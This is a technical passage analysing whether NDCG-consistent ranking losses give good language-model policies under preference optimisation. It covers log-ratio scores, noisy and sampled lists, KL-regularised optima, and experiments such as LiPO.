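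Language models that produce one token at a time aren't log-linear over whole responses, even if training changes only the final layer. Each token's probability has its own normaliser, which depends on the tokens before it. In the difference between two responses' log-probabilities, the normalisers cancel up to and including the first token where the responses differ, but generally not after that. If training changes only the final layer, the convexity result therefore applies to single-token answers, but in general not to longer ones.

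## Do the guarantees hold when each list is a sample of responses?

The guarantees hold if a fixed reward model grades the responses, because a single ordering of the responses is then correct for every list. If the grades are noisy, the order of two responses that maximizes NDCG can differ between lists, and no log-ratio score can produce both orders. The mix of sampled lists then determines which order the policy learns.

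### One score for every list

Classical consistency lets an item's score depend on the other items in its list, but a log-ratio score depends only on the prompt and the response, so a response has the same score in every list that contains it. This holds in *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), for example, which trains log-ratio scores on sets of candidate responses, even though it weights each pair by its effect on the list's DCG.

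Suppose response A always has label 1, while response B has label 2 with probability 0.4 and label 0 otherwise. The expected normalised gains depend on what else is in the list:

| List | A | B | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.710 | 0.330 | A first |
| A, B and a response with label 5 | 0.0309 | 0.0359 | B before A |

No per-response score is optimal for both lists. NDCG divides by the ideal DCG, which in the first list is 3.63 when B is good and 1 when B is bad, so A's small gain counts for much more when B is bad. In the second list, the excellent response raises these divisors to 33.4 and 31.6. Because they are almost equal, the optimal order follows the expected gains, which puts B (1.2) above A (1).

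Two lists of three responses can also conflict, because adding a response with label 0 to the first list changes neither A's value nor B's. The conflict doesn't require an exceptional companion either, since with two companions of label 2, A's value is 0.170 and B's is 0.176. A larger model doesn't remove the conflict, because even a policy that can set each response's probability separately and freely gives each response only one score.

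A ranker that reads the whole list can satisfy both demands by putting A first in one list and B first in the other. *RLPO* (2026), a method for ranking reviews, could do this because it adds to each item's own score a correction computed from the list and multiplied by a learned factor that starts at zero. But the corrected score isn't the log-ratio of a policy that writes each response without seeing the others.

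### Which labels avoid the conflict?

DCG avoids this problem whenever the distribution of a response's label doesn't depend on the list. The best order is then by expected gain, which depends only on the response itself. In the example, the best order under DCG puts B before A in both lists.

If a fixed reward model gives the labels, NDCG's normalization doesn't change the order of the gains, because each list has only one label vector and all its gains are divided by the same number. The reward model may be wrong about a response, but it makes the same mistake in every list that contains that response.

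Noisy labels are also harmless if they are binary and independent across responses. Let $p_i$ be the probability that response $i$ is good. Two responses' normalised gains differ only when exactly one of the two is good, and the ideal DCG is then the same whichever one it is. Call it $N_{ij}$; it still varies with the other labels. This gives

$$g_i - g_j = (p_i - p_j)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N_{ij}}\right],$$

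so the response with the higher probability of being good comes first in every list.

When lists are samples of responses, a per-response score can't always order every list correctly. In the ambiguous query at $p = 0.45$, 45% of raters like only response 1, and the rest like only responses 2 and 3. In a list of responses 1 and 2, the expected normalised gains are 0.45 and 0.55, so response 2 should come first. Adding response 3 gives the second group of raters two responses they like, which lowers response 2's expected normalised gain to 0.337, so response 1 should come first. A per-response score puts responses 1 and 2 in the same order in both lists, so it is wrong in one of them. The error lowers expected NDCG by 0.037 if it is in the first list and by 0.042 if it is in the second.

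| Labels | Same DCG order in every list? | Same NDCG order in every list? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for each response | yes | yes |
| Noisy binary labels, independent | yes | yes |
| Noisy binary labels, correlated | yes | not always |
| Noisy grades | yes | not always |
| Noisy ranks within the list | not always | not always |

The last row covers labels that give a response's rank within its list. *Global-Aware Edge Prioritization for Pose Graph Initialization* (2026), a computer-vision paper, gives the item at true rank $k$ in a list of $M$ items the label $M - k$. With three items, the labels are 2, 1 and 0, and the gains are 3, 1 and 0.

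Suppose B is better than A with probability 0.4 and worse otherwise, and a rater ranks them together with a third response, C. Suppose also that C's quality lies between B's two possible levels. The expected gains of A and B then depend on whether C is better or worse than A:

| Third response | A | B | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, always better than A | 0.6 | 1.2 | B before A |
| C, always worse than A | 2.2 | 1.2 | A before B |

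The ideal DCG is 3.63 in every case, so DCG and NDCG agree within each list. But the orders still conflict between lists, because a response's label now depends on its companions. **Labels assigned as ranks therefore lose even the DCG guarantee.**

Either of two assumptions keeps the expected order of two responses the same in every list. If the underlying ranking is fixed, as when a reward model produces it, the better response always gets the higher label. If rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model with one fixed strength per response, the stronger response has the higher expected gain in every list. B violates the second assumption because its quality varies much more than A's.

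### The right order with incompatible targets

Even when one order suits every list, the score differences that minimise a surrogate may vary from list to list. The repaired cross-entropy doesn't have this problem when labels are fixed. Its best scores are $\log G(r_i) - \log N(r)$ plus any constant. Because $\log N(r)$ is the same for every response in a list, the per-response score $\log G(r_i)$ minimises the loss on all lists at once, whatever the sampling distribution.

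Squared loss on normalised gains has the target $G(r_i)/N(r)$, which changes with the list. Suppose V always has label 1, W always has label 2, and three lists are equally frequent:

| List | Target for V | Target for W |
|---|---|---|
| V and W | 0.275 | 0.826 |
| V and a response with label 0 | 1 | – |
| W and a response with label 5 | – | 0.091 |
| Average | 0.638 | 0.459 |

When each response's score can be chosen freely, minimising squared loss fits the averages and ranks V above W. This ranking is wrong even though the labels are certain, the loss is consistent in the classical sense, and some choice of scores orders every list correctly.

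Fitting an offset for each list fixes this example but not all others. Suppose X has label 5 and Z has label 0, and the lists are {W, X, Z}, {V, Z} and {V, W}, with {V, W} appearing half as often as each of the other two. W then scores 0.18 below V. Squared loss on raw gains avoids the problem, and with fixed labels it finds the order that maximizes NDCG.

Independent sampling also preserves the order of the gains under ordinary squared loss. If the other responses in a list are held fixed, a response's normalised gain never falls as its own gain rises. The average target therefore preserves the order of the gains when the other responses are drawn independently from one policy. The failure above occurs only if weak responses appear mostly in weak lists and strong ones in strong lists, which can happen when a dataset combines lists from models of different quality.

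Reinforcement learning on groups of responses raises a similar issue. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a softmax to the log-ratios of $K$ sampled responses, using the policy that produced them as the reference. When that policy is also the starting point of the update, the target is a softmax of the rewards divided by a temperature. With a fixed temperature, the target score difference between two responses is the same in every group. In practice, the paper sets the temperature from each group's statistics, such as the standard deviation of its rewards. This keeps the order within each group but makes the target difference between two responses depend on the others.

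### What the sampling distribution decides

When lists conflict, training finds a compromise that may not have the best average NDCG. Suppose A and B appear with a third response that has label 5 in a share $q$ of the lists and label 0 in the rest. Squared loss ranks A and B by their average normalised gains, and a short calculation shows that the repaired cross-entropy does too. Both losses therefore put B before A when $q$ exceeds 0.987. That order gives the higher average NDCG only when $q$ exceeds 0.995, so between these values both losses produce the order with the lower average NDCG.

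The thresholds differ because neither loss uses NDCG's rank discounts. The discounts don't affect the best order within one list, but they do affect it across lists because, for the same difference in normalised gain, swapping A and B at ranks 2 and 3 changes NDCG only about a third as much as swapping them at ranks 1 and 2.

ApproxNDCG includes the discounts, and optimizing it leads to the best compromise when each response's score can be set freely, at least for a finite set of responses. The earlier consistency proof, which compares ApproxNDCG with the average NDCG of Plackett–Luce rankings, still applies because one random ranking of all the responses can determine the ranking of every list. Gradient descent can still stop at a local optimum.

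The sampler also determines which comparisons the data contain. If two responses each have probability 0.01 under the sampling policy, a list of eight contains a given one 7.7% of the time but both only 0.5% of the time. Lists that share other responses can still link the two indirectly. If all the lists imply compatible score differences, these indirect comparisons give the same order as direct ones. Otherwise, the result depends on which links are frequent, as in the example with W and V.

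A response with probability 0.0001 has a 45% chance of being absent from 1,000 lists of eight. If it is absent, the loss doesn't directly constrain its score. In a language model, the score then depends on how the shared parameters generalise from other responses, and consistency doesn't guarantee that they generalise correctly. Long responses are usually absent, since the same text rarely occurs twice.

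In some datasets, the source of a response determines its label. Suppose each list contains one human-written response with label 1, and a model wrote the rest, which have label 0. Let $h(y)$ and $q(y)$ be the probabilities that the human and the model write $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response in the list is the human's is proportional to $h(y)/q(y)$, so sorting by this ratio gives the NDCG-optimal order. If $h$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 0.6 for one response, and $h$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.1 for another, the second should rank higher. If the list instead contained all possible responses, with one relevant response drawn from $h$, the first should rank higher because the optimal order would depend only on $h$.

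Recommender systems trained with sampled softmax have the same problem. The usual correction subtracts $\log q(y)$ from every score inside the loss, which makes the optimal scores equal to $\log h(y)$ plus a constant. Log-ratio training with $\beta = 1$ includes this correction if the other responses were sampled from the reference policy, because $\log \pi_\theta$ serves as the score and the reference probability serves as $q$.

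Pu and colleagues find that, to second order, the sampled softmax loss with $k$ samples has bias $-\chi^2/(2k)$ and variance $\chi^2/k$, where $\chi^2 = \sum_y P(y)^2/q(y) - 1$ measures how far the model's distribution $P$ is from the sampler's distribution $q$. These formulas describe the value of the loss, not its minimiser. If the correction applies to every score, the minimiser is correct even with one negative sample, by the Bayes argument.

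The variance does affect training. If a policy raises one response's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 and scales the others down in proportion, $\chi^2$ is about 24. The formula gives a variance of 3 for eight samples, although it is only a rough guide when the policies are this far apart. About 92% of samples of eight from the old policy wouldn't contain that response. Sampling again from the current policy brings $\chi^2$ back to zero.

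### NDCG over a sample and over all responses

Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 items, one of which is relevant. Ranker X puts it at rank 1 half the time and at rank 5,000 otherwise, while ranker Y always puts it at rank 100. The table compares their NDCG on the full catalogue and on lists that contain the relevant item and three random others:

| Ranker | Full catalogue | Lists of four |
|---|---|---|
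| X | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Y | 0.15 | 0.99 |

The sample reverses the result because few items rank above 100. The formula in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) gives a probability of 0.97 that an item at rank 100 comes first in such a list. *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) and *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* (Krichene, 2020) show that sampled metrics can reverse comparisons between recommenders even on average. They also show that metrics become more alike as the sample shrinks. With one relevant item and one other, for example, expected NDCG is just 0.631 plus 0.369 times the probability of ranking the relevant item first.

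Sampling distorts training methods that weight errors by their effect on NDCG in the same way, because they compute the weights from ranks. *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024) therefore estimates an item's full rank from its rank in the sample. Even an unbiased estimate of the rank gives a biased estimate of the discount, since the discount is a nonlinear function of rank.

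NDCG over all possible responses isn't a sensible goal for a language model, because nearly all of them are gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ sequences of 200 tokens. NDCG over $K$ samples focuses on responses that the sampling policy produces, but small lists barely separate the best responses from the very good ones. In a list of four, a response that beats 99% of samples comes first 97% of the time, and one that beats 99.9% comes first 99.7% of the time.

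With fixed labels, the best order is the same for every $K$, so the choice of $K$ matters only for models that don't learn that order. With independent noisy grades, the best order can change with $K$. As $K$ grows, the ideal DCG varies less relative to its average, so the order that maximizes expected NDCG approaches the order of expected gains. Conflicts like the one between A and B are thus mainly a problem for short lists. If labels are correlated, however, the ideal DCG can still vary substantially at any list length, for instance when some raters like half of all responses and others like almost none.

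### Feedback on the top response only

So far every response in a list has had a label. Chaudhuri and Tewari (2016), in *Online Learning to Rank with Feedback at the Top*, study a learner that sees only the label of the item it ranked first. The learner plays $T$ rounds against an oblivious adversary, which chooses all the lists and labels in advance. In each round the learner scores the list and incurs a surrogate loss that depends on all the labels. Its regret is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the best fixed linear scorer in hindsight.

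**For any NDCG-consistent surrogate and any learning algorithm, an adversary can make this regret grow linearly with $T$.** The theorem uses the characterisation of consistency that requires a unique minimiser.

The proof uses two distributions of binary labels for three items:

| | Mean labels | Expected normalised gains | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.353, 0.392, 0.323 | 2, 1, 3 |
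| Second distribution | 0.45, 0.45, 0.40 | 0.334, 0.334, 0.400 | 3 first |

As with the two populations of users described earlier, the learner can't use the top item's label to distinguish the two distributions, and scores that minimise the loss under one are a fixed distance from optimal under the other.

Independent draws from one of these distributions are enough to make the learner fail, so the adversary doesn't have to react to the learner or change its behaviour over time. The theorem is still a worst-case result, because it shows only that each algorithm fails for some source of labels. That source must produce correlated labels. If binary labels were independent, their means would determine the whole distribution, and the learner could estimate those means by trying each item at the top of the list.

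DCG is easier to learn than NDCG from partial feedback. *Online Ranking with Top-1 Feedback* (2014) measures regret in the metric itself and finds that the best achievable worst-case regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ for DCG but as $T$ for NDCG. Zhang and Tewari (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, show that for DCG with binary labels the rate stays at $T^{2/3}$ until the learner sees all but one of the labels, and then improves to $T^{1/2}$.

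Chaudhuri and Tewari left open the case of NDCG with feedback on two or more items. Their framework does imply a result for three items with binary labels. There, the only part of each item's normalised gain that depends jointly on all three labels is the same for every item. This part cancels when one ranking's NDCG is subtracted from another's, so feedback on the top two items is enough to estimate the difference. The general theory of such games, which Zhang and Tewari review, then allows regret of order $T^{2/3}$ for NDCG itself.

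The theorem assumes that the learner chooses one item and sees only that item's grade. It therefore doesn't apply directly to preference data that mark only the best of $K$ responses, because the annotator has compared all $K$ but gives no grades. It doesn't apply at all when a reward model grades every response.

Even with unlimited independent data, best-only marks may not determine the best order under NDCG. In the two-item example that ruled out ListMLE, item 2 is best with probability 0.6 in both cases, so the marks are distributed identically, but the best order under NDCG starts with item 2 in one case and item 1 in the other. If each list has exactly one good response, the mark reveals every label, and cross-entropy is consistent for each list separately. But the mark still depends on which other responses are in the list. Suppose a list contains A and B, and B is better with probability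 0.4. The annotator marks A 60% of the time. If C, which is always better than A, is added, the annotator never marks A but still marks B 40% of the time.

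## Does ordering log-probability ratios correctly give a better policy?

If the log-ratio scores order all possible responses correctly, the policy's expected reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. A correct order over a few sampled responses does not guarantee this, because training can move probability to responses outside the list. The order also does not determine how far the policy moves from the reference, which depends on the sizes of the scores. Two NDCG-consistent losses can therefore produce very different policies.

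### Changes relative to the reference

A log-ratio score measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how large that probability is. Suppose training lowers one response's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raises another's from 0.01 to 0.02. Their log-ratios, before multiplication by $\beta$, are −0.18 and 0.69, so the second response ranks first. If the second response is better, NDCG is 1, but the model still produces the worse response 25 times as often.

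For pairs, Wills and colleagues measure this order by "contextual preference accuracy", the share of preference judgments for which the policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, with half credit if the ratio is unchanged. They prove that minimising the expected logistic loss over all pairwise predictors maximises this accuracy, and describe the result as a standard consequence of the theory of logistic loss. For lists with one good and one bad response, expected NDCG increases with this accuracy.

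A model can order the log-probability ratios correctly even if the preferred response remains less probable than the other, and even if both responses lose probability. High accuracy on this ordering therefore doesn't show that the model generates better responses.

Training can order two responses correctly while greatly reducing the probability of both. Suppose two responses with gains 3 and 1 start at probabilities 0.30 and 0.20, every other response has gain 0, and training moves the two to 0.03 and 0.01. NDCG on the pair is 1, because the better response's probability fell by a smaller factor. But the expected gain of a generated response falls from 1.10 to 0.10. A shift-invariant loss doesn't measure this drop, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) links such drops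 in probability to the lack of information in preference pairs about how good each response is.

### When a correct order is enough

The problem disappears if the order is correct over all responses, as a short derivation shows. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of a response and $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the probability ratio, which increases with the log-ratio score. The average of $w$ under the reference policy is 1, so

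$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big(w(y) - w(y')\big).$$

If a response with a higher reward always has a higher ratio, no term is negative. **A policy whose log-ratios order all responses correctly therefore has an expected reward at least as high as the reference policy's.** The same holds for any increasing function of the reward.

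A nearly perfect order isn't enough. In the following example, the four responses are the only possible ones:

| Response | Gain | Reference probability | Policy probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.05 | 0.0710 | 1.42 |
| B | 3 | 0.05 | 0.0705 | 1.41 |
| C | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1585 | 0.40 |
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0.7000 | 1.40 |

The log-ratios give the order A, B, D, C, with an NDCG of 0.99. But the expected gain falls from 0.90 to 0.87, because C and D, the only misordered pair, make up most of the model's output. NDCG weights that pair by its ranks, the lowest in the list, and not by how often the responses occur.

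*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) generalizes this objection. It requires an evaluation to respect both the raters' preferences and how often the model produces each response. Zhang and Ranganath prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. This win rate takes some increasing function of the probability that a rater prefers the model's response to a competitor's, and averages it over responses from both. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the frequency condition, whether one sorts by log-ratio or by likelihood, and NDCG on a fixed set of lists fails it for the same reason.

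A wrong order can also make the policy worse than the reference. Gopalan and colleagues show this with their one-parameter policy, which can't express the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. With $\beta = 1$ and comparisons only between the responses with rewards 2 and 1, the DPO solution lowers the expected reward from 2 to 1.85. Maximising reward under a penalty on divergence from the reference can't lower the expected reward below the reference's, because the reference is always available and has no penalty.

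### How often is the better response also the likelier one?

Since a model generates text from its probabilities, some researchers have measured the likelihood order directly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, first derive what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers response $y_w$ to $y_l$ and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO optimum satisfies

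$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the example with probabilities 0.60 and 0.01, the worse response is 60 times as likely as the better one under the reference policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, perfect training multiplies the better response's odds against the worse one by 57.7, slightly too little to reverse their order. With $\beta = 1$, reversing it would require more than 98% of raters to prefer the better response.

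In practice, training falls well short of this optimum. On a validation set with several raters per pair, four preference-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40–42% of pairs. Preferred responses are often longer, which lowers their probability. Dividing log-likelihoods by length raised the figure to only 53–54%, whereas perfect training would have reached 73–98% at a typical $\beta$. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong likelihood order had changed order by the time the validation loss was lowest.

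The DPO loss can fall a long way without changing the likelihood order. For the pair above with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss starts at 0.693 and is 0.650 once the probabilities reach 0.50 and 0.02. The order changes only when the loss falls below 0.509. For long responses, the reference can give the worse one a probability $e^{50}$ times higher, and the loss must then fall below 0.007 before the order changes.

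Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that almost half of the training pairs that DPO's log-ratios ordered correctly had the opposite order by average log-likelihood per token. Their method uses that average as the score, so the score and the average log-likelihood always give the same order. However, it drops the reference policy, so the identity behind DPO no longer applies.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) studies a family of losses for ranked responses whose optimal log-ratios never reverse the true order. It proves that the likelihoods also follow this order if $\beta$ is small enough for the learned score gaps to outweigh any higher likelihood the reference model gives to worse responses. In experiments with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the likelihood order remained far from the target order after training. The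 rank correlation between length-normalised likelihood and the target order was 0.03 before training, 0.10 after DPO, 0.11 after training with the ListMLE loss and 0.16 with the paper's best loss. A model that started at 0.44 reached only 0.45 with DPO, so its likelihood order still came mostly from the reference model.

A low likelihood accuracy doesn't by itself mean that training failed. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, and a good answer can have a low probability because it is long or because many other wordings are equally good. Chen and colleagues don't recommend using the accuracy to measure quality. They found that accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but win rate later fell while accuracy kept rising. *SimPO* reports a similar pattern for its own score. As the required margin increased, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, while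 win rate first rose and then fell. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also reports that policies trained on a fixed dataset classified preference pairs better than policies trained on their own samples, but generated worse responses.

### The sizes of the scores

NDCG depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy depends exponentially on their values. A score difference of $\delta$ multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

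Take three responses with expected normalised gains 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let $\beta = 0.1$. The repaired cross-entropy sets the score difference between the first two to $\log(0.6/0.3) = 0.693$, which multiplies the first response's odds over the second by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Squared loss with a fitted offset sets the difference to 0.3, which multiplies the odds by $e^3$, or about 20. ApproxNDCG has no finite optimum, so the factor grows without limit as training continues. If the three responses are the only ones and the reference policy is uniform, the resulting policies are:

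| Loss | First over second | Second over third | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, fitted offset | × 20 | × 7.4 | 94.7%, 4.7%, 0.6% |
| Cross-entropy on normalised gains | × 1,024 | × 59,049 | 99.9%, 0.1%, 0.0% |
| ApproxNDCG, in the limit | unbounded | unbounded | 100%, 0%, 0% |

All three order the list correctly. Changing $\beta$ can't make the first two losses agree in general. With $\beta = 0.231$, cross-entropy also multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by 20, but it multiplies the odds of the second over the third by 116 instead of 7.4.

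The same freedom exists in reinforcement learning on groups of responses. Qu and colleagues show that several common methods implicitly share the softmax target described earlier and differ mainly in its temperature. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct, with reward 1, and the others have reward 0. The target puts the responses in the same order at each temperature, but it gives the correct response 2.7 times the weight of each wrong one if the temperature is 1, about 21 times if it is the standard deviation of the rewards (0.33), and almost 3,000 times if it is their mean (0.125).

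### Which losses give the KL-regularised optimum?

The objective behind DPO, which penalises Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, gives one standard for how large score differences should be. At its optimum, they equal the reward differences. If the rewards are the normalised gains 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, minimising squared loss with a fitted offset therefore gives the optimum, whereas minimising cross-entropy gives the optimum for a reward equal to the logarithm of the gain.

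In the example with a uniform reference, the two losses give nearly the same penalised objective, 0.496 for squared loss and 0.491 for cross-entropy. The difference grows when the best response is rare. Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards 0.6 and 0.3, and the reference gives the better one with probability 0.1%. Squared loss raises this to 2% and cross-entropy to 51%. Cross-entropy has the higher expected reward, 0.45 against 0.31, but its KL penalty of 0.28 reduces its penalised objective to 0.17, below the untrained reference's 0.30. The penalty exists largely to guard against errors in the rewards, so whether cross-entropy gives a worse policy depends on how much one trusts them.

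Each loss recovers the optimum under its own assumption about the labels:

| Loss on log-ratio scores | Score difference at the minimum | Recovers the optimum if |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log-odds of the preference | preferences follow Bradley–Terry, with reward differences as log-odds |
| ListMLE | difference in log-strength | rankings follow Plackett–Luce, with rewards as log-strengths |
| Squared loss on rating gaps | average rating gap | ratings have the right differences on average |
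| ListNet, softmax of rewards as targets | reward difference | each response has a fixed reward |
| Cross-entropy on normalised gains | difference in $\log g$ | the reward is $\log g$ |
| Squared loss on normalised gains, fitted offset | difference in $g$ | the reward is $g$ |

These conditions assume a policy flexible enough to reach the required scores. The last two rows apply to a fixed list, because a response's normalised gain can change with the other responses in the list.

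ListMLE and ListNet are inconsistent with NDCG, but each can recover the optimal KL-regularised policy under the right label model. The repaired cross-entropy is consistent with NDCG but generally does not recover that policy if the gains are the rewards. Consistency with NDCG is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the optimal policy.

The Bradley–Terry assumption constrains the preference probabilities as well as their order. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, it requires that 77.8% prefer A to C. With any other figure, the model cannot fit the preferences exactly, even if A, B, C is clearly the right order. Squared loss on rating gaps does not require preferences to follow such a rule. Viano and colleagues derive it as a maximum-likelihood method by assuming that rating gaps are normally distributed, but only the mean gap determines where the loss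 is smallest.

### The case for training on order

Matching reward differences is only desirable if the sizes of those differences are meaningful. A reward model trained on comparisons may order responses well even though the unit of its scores is arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the KL-regularised optimum as dividing $\beta$ by 10, but it leaves DPO and ListMLE unchanged if the labels are the resulting rankings. Order is also useful when scores have no common scale. Yamashita and colleagues use it to combine several verifiers. Their loss is based on the total probability of all rankings compatible with the verifiers' partial order, and is zero when that order ranks no response above another.

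An order-based loss ignores how far apart the labels are. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a loss treats the labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the labels always give the same order, the optimal DPO score differences are infinite, so how far the policy moves depends on when training stops.

Noisy comparisons contain information about reward differences, but large differences are hard to learn from them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the lower-reward response is preferred about once in 150 comparisons when the reward gap is 5, and about once in 22,000 when it is 10. For this reason, the known guarantees for ranking-only methods get exponentially worse as the range of rewards grows. Viano and colleagues prove that learning from rating gaps avoids this dependence, even with some error in the ratings.

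Normalised gains keep some information about size, but multiplying all gains in a list by the same number doesn't change them. They also never exceed 1, which limits how far squared loss with a fitted offset can shift the odds on a fixed list, however extreme one reward is. Someone still has to choose how to convert rewards into labels, and the exponential gain makes that choice matter. Liu and colleagues use each response's average predicted probability of beating the responses in its list, which removes the reward model's unit but makes the label depend on the list. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, work on routing and packing problems rather than language models. They weight each pair by its reward gap divided by the average gap in the batch, so a gap of 10 counts for more than a gap of 0.01,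 but training doesn't depend heavily on the unit.

Another argument for using NDCG is that it emphasizes the top of the list. Liu and colleagues weight each DPO pair by the difference in gain times the difference in discount. For four correctly ordered responses with labels 3, 2, 1 and 0, the top pair gets 21 times the weight of the bottom pair, whereas DPO on all pairs weights them equally. This weighting makes sense once the policy puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring responses, because the order of the rest then hardly affects what it generates. It makes less sense early in training, when the responses with the largest log-ratios may still be rare and a pair at the bottom of the list may account for most of the output.

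## What have experiments with NDCG-based losses found?

Ravikumar and colleagues found that making inconsistent losses consistent improved rankings on real data, but this change also alters how much each query counts in training. On language models, losses modelled on NDCG have often beaten DPO and ListMLE by a small margin. Consistency can't explain those results, because the labels nearly always come from a fixed reward model or verifier, and with fixed labels, minimizing most of the inconsistent losses also gives the right order. The choice of score, the value of $\beta$ and the number of responses have often mattered as much as the loss.

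### Ranking benchmarks

Ravikumar and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether consistency improves ranking. They compared inconsistent listwise losses with versions modified to be consistent. The consistent versions ranked better on real-world datasets, and a new surrogate suggested by the theory did better still.

However, dividing by the ideal DCG also keeps queries with high grades from dominating the loss. Suppose two queries have one relevant page each, graded 4 in the first and 1 in the second, so the gains are 15 and 1. If the model gives each relevant page a score of 0, the squared loss on raw gains is 225 for the first query and 1 for the second. After the division, the loss is 1 for both. A limited model trained on raw gains therefore fits mainly the queries with high grades, whereas NDCG weights all queries equally. The division could help such a model even if the labels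 contained no noise.

The further improvement from the new surrogate can't be due to consistency alone, since the repaired losses were already consistent. Similarly, Acharyya and colleagues found that two consistent losses performed very differently on MQ2007.

Buffoni and colleagues tested their weighted pairwise loss on benchmark data, with weights for DCG and for NDCG. They call it competitive with existing pairwise losses but don't claim it is better. The new loss differs from the existing ones in both the pairs it includes and their weights, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Comparing DCG and NDCG weights within the new loss would be more controlled, because only the divisor differs.

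Two later comparisons provide less evidence about consistency. Bruch reported that his cross-entropy loss ranked better than existing methods such as LambdaMART and was more robust. But LambdaMART's gradients differ from those of cross-entropy in many ways, and Bruch's loss is consistent only under special conditions. Pu and colleagues found that their squared approximation, RG², ranked about as well as softmax loss or better, and trained faster. Both losses are consistent when each list has one relevant item, so the comparison tested speed and approximation.

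In 2012, Lan, Guo and colleagues instead took the benchmarks as a reason to question the assumptions behind the inconsistency proofs. Pairwise methods work well in practice even though theorists had proved them inconsistent, so the proofs may rely on label distributions that real data rarely contain. This possibility motivated their rank-differentiable assumption.

The argument is reasonable, but good benchmark results are weak evidence for that assumption. Inconsistent losses can also do well because many benchmarks have one set of grades per query, or because the effect of inconsistency is too small to notice.

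### LiPO: seven losses on the same data

The LiPO experiments of 2024 compared seven losses, all using the same log-ratio score with $\beta = 0.05$. Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful answers in dialogue. They sampled eight responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model that also served as the reference. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's label was its average probability of winning.

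The paper's own method, LiPO-λ, applies DPO to all pairs and weights each pair by its effect on DCG. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a PaLM 2 model preferred to the target text in the fine-tuning data. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 percentage point.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss on labels | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy, each response separately | 49.3 | 25.7 |
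| Softmax cross-entropy, labels over their sum | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| Hinge loss on all pairs (SLiC) | 67.2 | 42.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| ListMLE | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

Each prompt has one list with one set of labels, so minimizing any of these losses orders the responses correctly if the policy can reach the required scores. Yet the win rates for summaries range from 40% to 68%.

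Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the first two losses to the lack of comparisons between responses. They add that softmax cross-entropy suits sparse labels, such as clicks, better than it suits a set of eight plausible responses.

Another possible reason is that the targets train the policy to imitate its own samples, including the bad ones. If the reward model's probabilities for the two outcomes of each comparison sum to one, the labels in a list average 0.5. With $\beta = 0.05$, squared loss then trains the policy to multiply the probability of an average response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even for a poor response with label 0.2, the target is $e^4$, or about 55, times its original probability.

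For a label $\psi$, the target score under sigmoid cross-entropy is $\log\frac{\psi}{1-\psi}$, which is negative when $\psi < 0.5$. Sigmoid cross-entropy did better than squared loss on both tasks, as this explanation predicts, but its targets are also further apart than those of squared loss, which could also account for the difference.

The size of the score differences may explain part of the remaining gap. For two responses with labels 0.8 and 0.2, softmax cross-entropy is lowest at a score difference of 1.39. The hinge loss reaches zero only when every pair of scores is at least 1 apart, so the scores of eight responses with different labels must span at least 7. DPO and ListMLE have no finite optimum when the order is fixed. Training stops before reaching these limits, but the hinge loss, DPO and ListMLE keep pushing scores apart for longer than softmax cross-entropy does.

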